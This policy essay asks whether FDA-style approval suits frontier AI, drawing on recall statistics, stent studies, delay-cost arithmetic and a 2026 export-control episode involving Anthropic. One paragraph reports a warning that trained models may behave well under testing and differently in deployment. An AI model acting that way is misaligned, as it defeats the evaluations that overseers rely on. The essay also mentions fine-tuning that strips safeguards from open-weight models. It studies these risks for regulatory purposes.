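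AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that FDA-style review fits finished applications best, because a regulator can test a specific claim about them. The possible harms of the general model underneath may be impossible to list in advance, and the institute suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. But a regulator that reviewed only applications would miss people who use a general model directly, for example to plan a cyberattack.

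AI is easier to test than devices in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of automated tests in the time a hospital takes to recruit a few patients, and can repeat them on every new version. Device makers often go without clinical data partly because trials are slow and expensive, so the device record may lead us to underestimate how much testing AI developers will do.

A hip implant cannot adjust its behavior when it is being tested, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may lead advanced AI models to behave well in tests and differently in use. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem, though researchers may learn something by studying a model's internal workings.

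### One fault and many users

Most device failures harm one patient at a time. If a device has a million users and a defect that harms one in 1,000 of them, about 1,000 people would be hurt over time, and the maker can act after the first few reports. Now suppose an AI model also has a million users, and a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a fault that harms them all at once. The expected number of victims is again 1,000, but there is a 99.9% chance that the fault hurts no one and a 0.1% chance that it hurts a million people without warning.

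The device record greatly understates the risk of many AI products failing at once. The Philips machines shared a flaw, but their foam broke down at different times in different homes, and complaints warned the company. The Ada Lovelace Institute is particularly concerned about companies that build their products on the same model, since a single fault could make all those products fail together.

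Many of a model's mistakes are more ordinary, such as a wrong answer about a medicine, which usually harms the person who asked. The device record is a better guide to these mistakes.

### Switching a model off

Frontier developers run most of their models on computers they control or rent, and they can withdraw these hosted models from all users within hours. Device recalls can take years, and many patients keep a recalled implant. The device record therefore overstates how long it takes to correct a hosted model. Someone must still notice the fault and decide to act, and a quick withdrawal can disrupt businesses that rely on the model.

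Device recalls are far too optimistic a guide to recalling AI models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone can keep a copy, run it privately and use fine-tuning to weaken its safeguards. The developer cannot get those copies back, even if it stops offering the download.

Even an unreleased model can be dangerous. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but a thief could copy a model's weights and use them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need regulators' approval for some large training runs, before there is a product to review.

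### Models that change faster than reviewers work

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* misleadingly compares the 10 to 15 months that AI models often stay on the market with the 10 to 15 years that drugs take to develop. The drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of research and trials. The FDA's 90-day target for a 510(k) would still be a substantial delay, equal to 20% to 30% of a model's time on the market.

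Rapid replacement also leaves less time to find faults. Half of the recalled AI-enabled devices that Ren and colleagues studied were recalled about 15 months or more after authorisation. By that age, many AI models have been replaced, perhaps by a successor with the same fault. The device record therefore overstates how many faults users and developers of frontier AI will find, although a model on sale for a shorter time can also do less harm.

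### How little a clean record proves

Serious device failures are common enough to estimate how often they occur. From more than 28,000 cleared devices, Dubin and colleagues estimated a Class I recall rate of 0.8%, give or take about 0.1 percentage points. There is no comparable rate for the gravest AI harms, such as a model helping someone to make and use a biological weapon. The absence of such a disaster so far is weak evidence that a developer's models are safe, because there have been few releases.

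Suppose each release has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that n releases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

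| Releases without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty clean releases are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 10%, though the rate could also be close to zero. Similarly, a random sample of 30 cleared devices would have about a 79% chance of including none with a Class I recall. With devices, however, researchers can check the other 28,000.

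Past AI releases are even weaker evidence of safety than the formula assumes. One company's models share data and methods, so they are not independent, and newer models can do things older ones could not. Thirty safe releases of weaker models may therefore be almost no evidence that the next one is safe.

Developers and regulators can instead measure something that comes before a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell describe how drug regulators often accept a stand-in for survival, such as tumour growth. The equivalent for AI might be how much a model helps a novice with the steps towards a weapon, which researchers can test many times without hurting anyone. But cancer researchers can eventually check whether changes in tumour growth predict survival, while nobody can check a test for AI catastrophes this way until catastrophes happen. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined.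 Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

### Could regulators adapt the FDA's approach?

Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell use the term, has two parts. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Each part strengthens the other, because a company tests more carefully if it needs the regulator's approval. A company with more products on the way also has reason to keep the regulator's trust.

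Carpenter and Ezell think this system would fit frontier AI poorly if governments simply copied it. They see two main obstacles. First, regulators would struggle to enforce rules on testing and release, and might not know about a model if its developer kept quiet or worked in another country. Second, there are no established measures of catastrophic risk.

Carpenter and Ezell do not consider these obstacles permanent. Governments could begin with lighter rules, such as registering models and reporting incidents, and learn from them how to define a regulated model and which tests are informative. Large training runs use so much computing power that data centres could help to reveal unreported ones. International agreements would make it harder for developers to escape the rules by moving. The FDA's powers also grew slowly. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from sale but not review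 them first. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and since 1962 manufacturers have had to prove that their drugs work. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this gradual approach, a disaster could happen before regulators have learned enough.

A comparison that treats testing in patients before sale as the norm for devices fits PMA much better than 510(k). An AI review modelled on 510(k) would be quicker and easier to set up, but it would also have the weaknesses that the recall record shows.

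The Ada Lovelace Institute wants approval to be required sooner for the most capable models. It accepts that regulators do not yet have good standards, and proposes light requirements at first, with strict transparency, so that regulators can learn from each review what to require next. Until there are agreed standards, developers would have to convince the regulator that their models are safe. The institute cites a medicine made with a toxic solvent that killed more than 100 people in 1937. The next year, Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. The institute argues that governments should not wait for a similar disaster with AI.

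The AI Now Institute agrees that regulators have the most leverage before a release, when a company needs permission to sell. The record after release supports this, since device recalls are almost always voluntary and drug companies have been slow to finish studies they promised. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments (31%) five years later, according to research cited by Carpenter and Ezell. But the institute takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, and the experts it consulted did not reach a consensus.

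The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends mandatory industry fees to give the regulator enough staff. But the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA already gets about 65% of its funding from such fees, by one estimate, and negotiates with companies over how to use the money. A levy with terms that companies could not negotiate would reduce this problem. The regulator might still have to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also sell AI products.

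Binding review also has support inside the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June 2026, and Axios reported on it that day in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei models his proposal on aircraft regulation. Qualified third parties would have to test large models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. This goes well beyond the White House accord, which lets nobody block a release. Anthropic would have to follow these rules, but it could afford them more easily than a small rival.

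### A licence without a rulebook

Two days after that essay, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, even inside the United States. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, saying the ban was too hard to enforce otherwise. In July, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, argued that the United States now had "a licensing system in disguise".

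The Cato Institute mainly objects that nobody outside the government knew what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. The government offered no public standard, published reasoning or clear way to appeal, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. The Cato Institute also opposes FDA-style approval but prefers it to these controls, because Congress defines the FDA's powers and the agency has to give technical reasons. It wants Congress to create a narrower system with clear limits.

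This criticism is convincing. Harrison.ai, by contrast, got detailed reasons for the FDA's refusal and could answer them in public. The Cato Institute's claim that companies avoiding the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation is less convincing. Anthropic said it had worked with officials on testing and received assurances that the model was safe. The episode suggests that cooperation gives a company little protection, but it doesn't suggest that a company would be punished for refusing to cooperate.

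The device record comes from reviewers bound by published rules, so it is too optimistic a guide to a government that isn't bound by them. Clear rules also speed up review. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than later ones. The newness of the technology made little difference, but approval was noticeably faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines.

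A formal system could still become political. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that companies would compete to please regulators and that a government in dispute with a developer could hold up its products. To prevent this, Amodei would limit the power to the four listed risks and add protections against favouritism. Castro also argues that models are more like speech than drugs, and American law has long rejected government approval of speech before publication. Courts have had no such reason to object to the review of hip implants, so AI review is less legally secure.

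### What a delay costs

Recall records leave out the people who died waiting for good products. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but not for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article reports expert estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for harmful drugs but seldom notices the "invisible graveyard" of patients who went without treatment.

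*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) examines the benefits and harms of a law under which drug companies pay fees and the FDA commits to faster decisions. It estimates that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the law and later withdrawn caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years.

The second figure is probably far too low, because it relies on reports to the FDA, which miss most cases. The painkiller Vioxx alone may have caused at least 88,000 heart attacks in the United States before Merck withdrew it in 2004. If 44% were fatal and each person who died lost about 16 years of life, the total would exceed 600,000 years, about twice the highest estimate of the years saved by faster review. A slower review might not have stopped Vioxx, but one bad decision about a widely used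 product can outweigh years of good ones, and frontier models have far more users than most drugs.

The best evidence on devices comes from coronary stents, small tubes that hold open the heart's arteries. Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020) compared stents in the EU and the United States from 2004 to 2013. The United States required much more testing. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors, and got new ones about ten months earlier. But 85% of the stents approved in the United States had a published clinical trial, compared with 20% of those sold only in Europe.

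Grennan and Town built an economic model to weigh the better information from longer trials against the delay and cost. The best policy was statistically indistinguishable from American practice and required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU's. They found that the EU could raise the total benefit to patients and makers by 3% to 7% with more testing. In a summary on an LSE blog, they caution against applying the result more broadly. Stents were high-risk devices that doctors followed closely, and the study measured the value of learning how well stents worked, not of preventing rare disasters.

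Two of Grennan and Town's findings are still relevant to AI. Longer testing was worth more when the existing products were good, since patients who had to wait lost less. People waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the old one, unlike a patient with no other treatment. Grennan and Town also found that European doctors learned almost nothing from using the stents, because nobody systematically linked the stents to patients' results. Learning as much after sale as from a trial, at no extra cost, would have raised the total benefit by 15% to 18%. A developer that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, so the device record may understate how much AI developers can learn after release. That would favour shorter reviews for ordinary faults, but not for a disaster that happens before anyone has learned to prevent it.

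Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how much damage a disaster would do and how much the review lowers its odds. Suppose a new model is worth $1 billion a month more to its users than the old one, and a review takes three months. The delay costs $3 billion. If the review cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents an expected loss of $5 billion, which is more than the delay costs. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the expected saving is only $500 million, and the review costs more than it saves. People who disagree about review often disagree about these odds, and there are too few past releases, only a few dozen, to settle the question.

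Delay can also make people less safe if it keeps a model from those who would use it to fix security flaws. Castro adds that criminals could turn to downloadable models from other countries, which an American regulator could not stop. Giving defenders early access would reduce the first problem. The availability of foreign models is harder to solve, but it matters less when the model under review can do things that no downloadable model can.

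### Who can afford a review

Large companies can pay for lawyers and wait for approval more easily than small ones. Stern found that small companies were less likely to launch the first device of a new kind. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among those that went first than among those that followed. Small companies may have other reasons to avoid going first, but Rogers also found that lighter review increased innovation most among smaller and less experienced device makers.

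Regulators can lower this barrier. Published guidelines would help newcomers most, since established companies already know what reviewers expect. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small developers with few users, and Amodei's proposal would exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. Such a threshold needs regular revision because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing power.

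Approval may harm competition less at the frontier than the device evidence suggests, because the cost of training already keeps most small companies out. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may even depend on having few companies, because a regulator can watch a handful of developers but not thousands. If training becomes much cheaper, small companies will compete more easily, but regulators will also have more trouble knowing which models exist.
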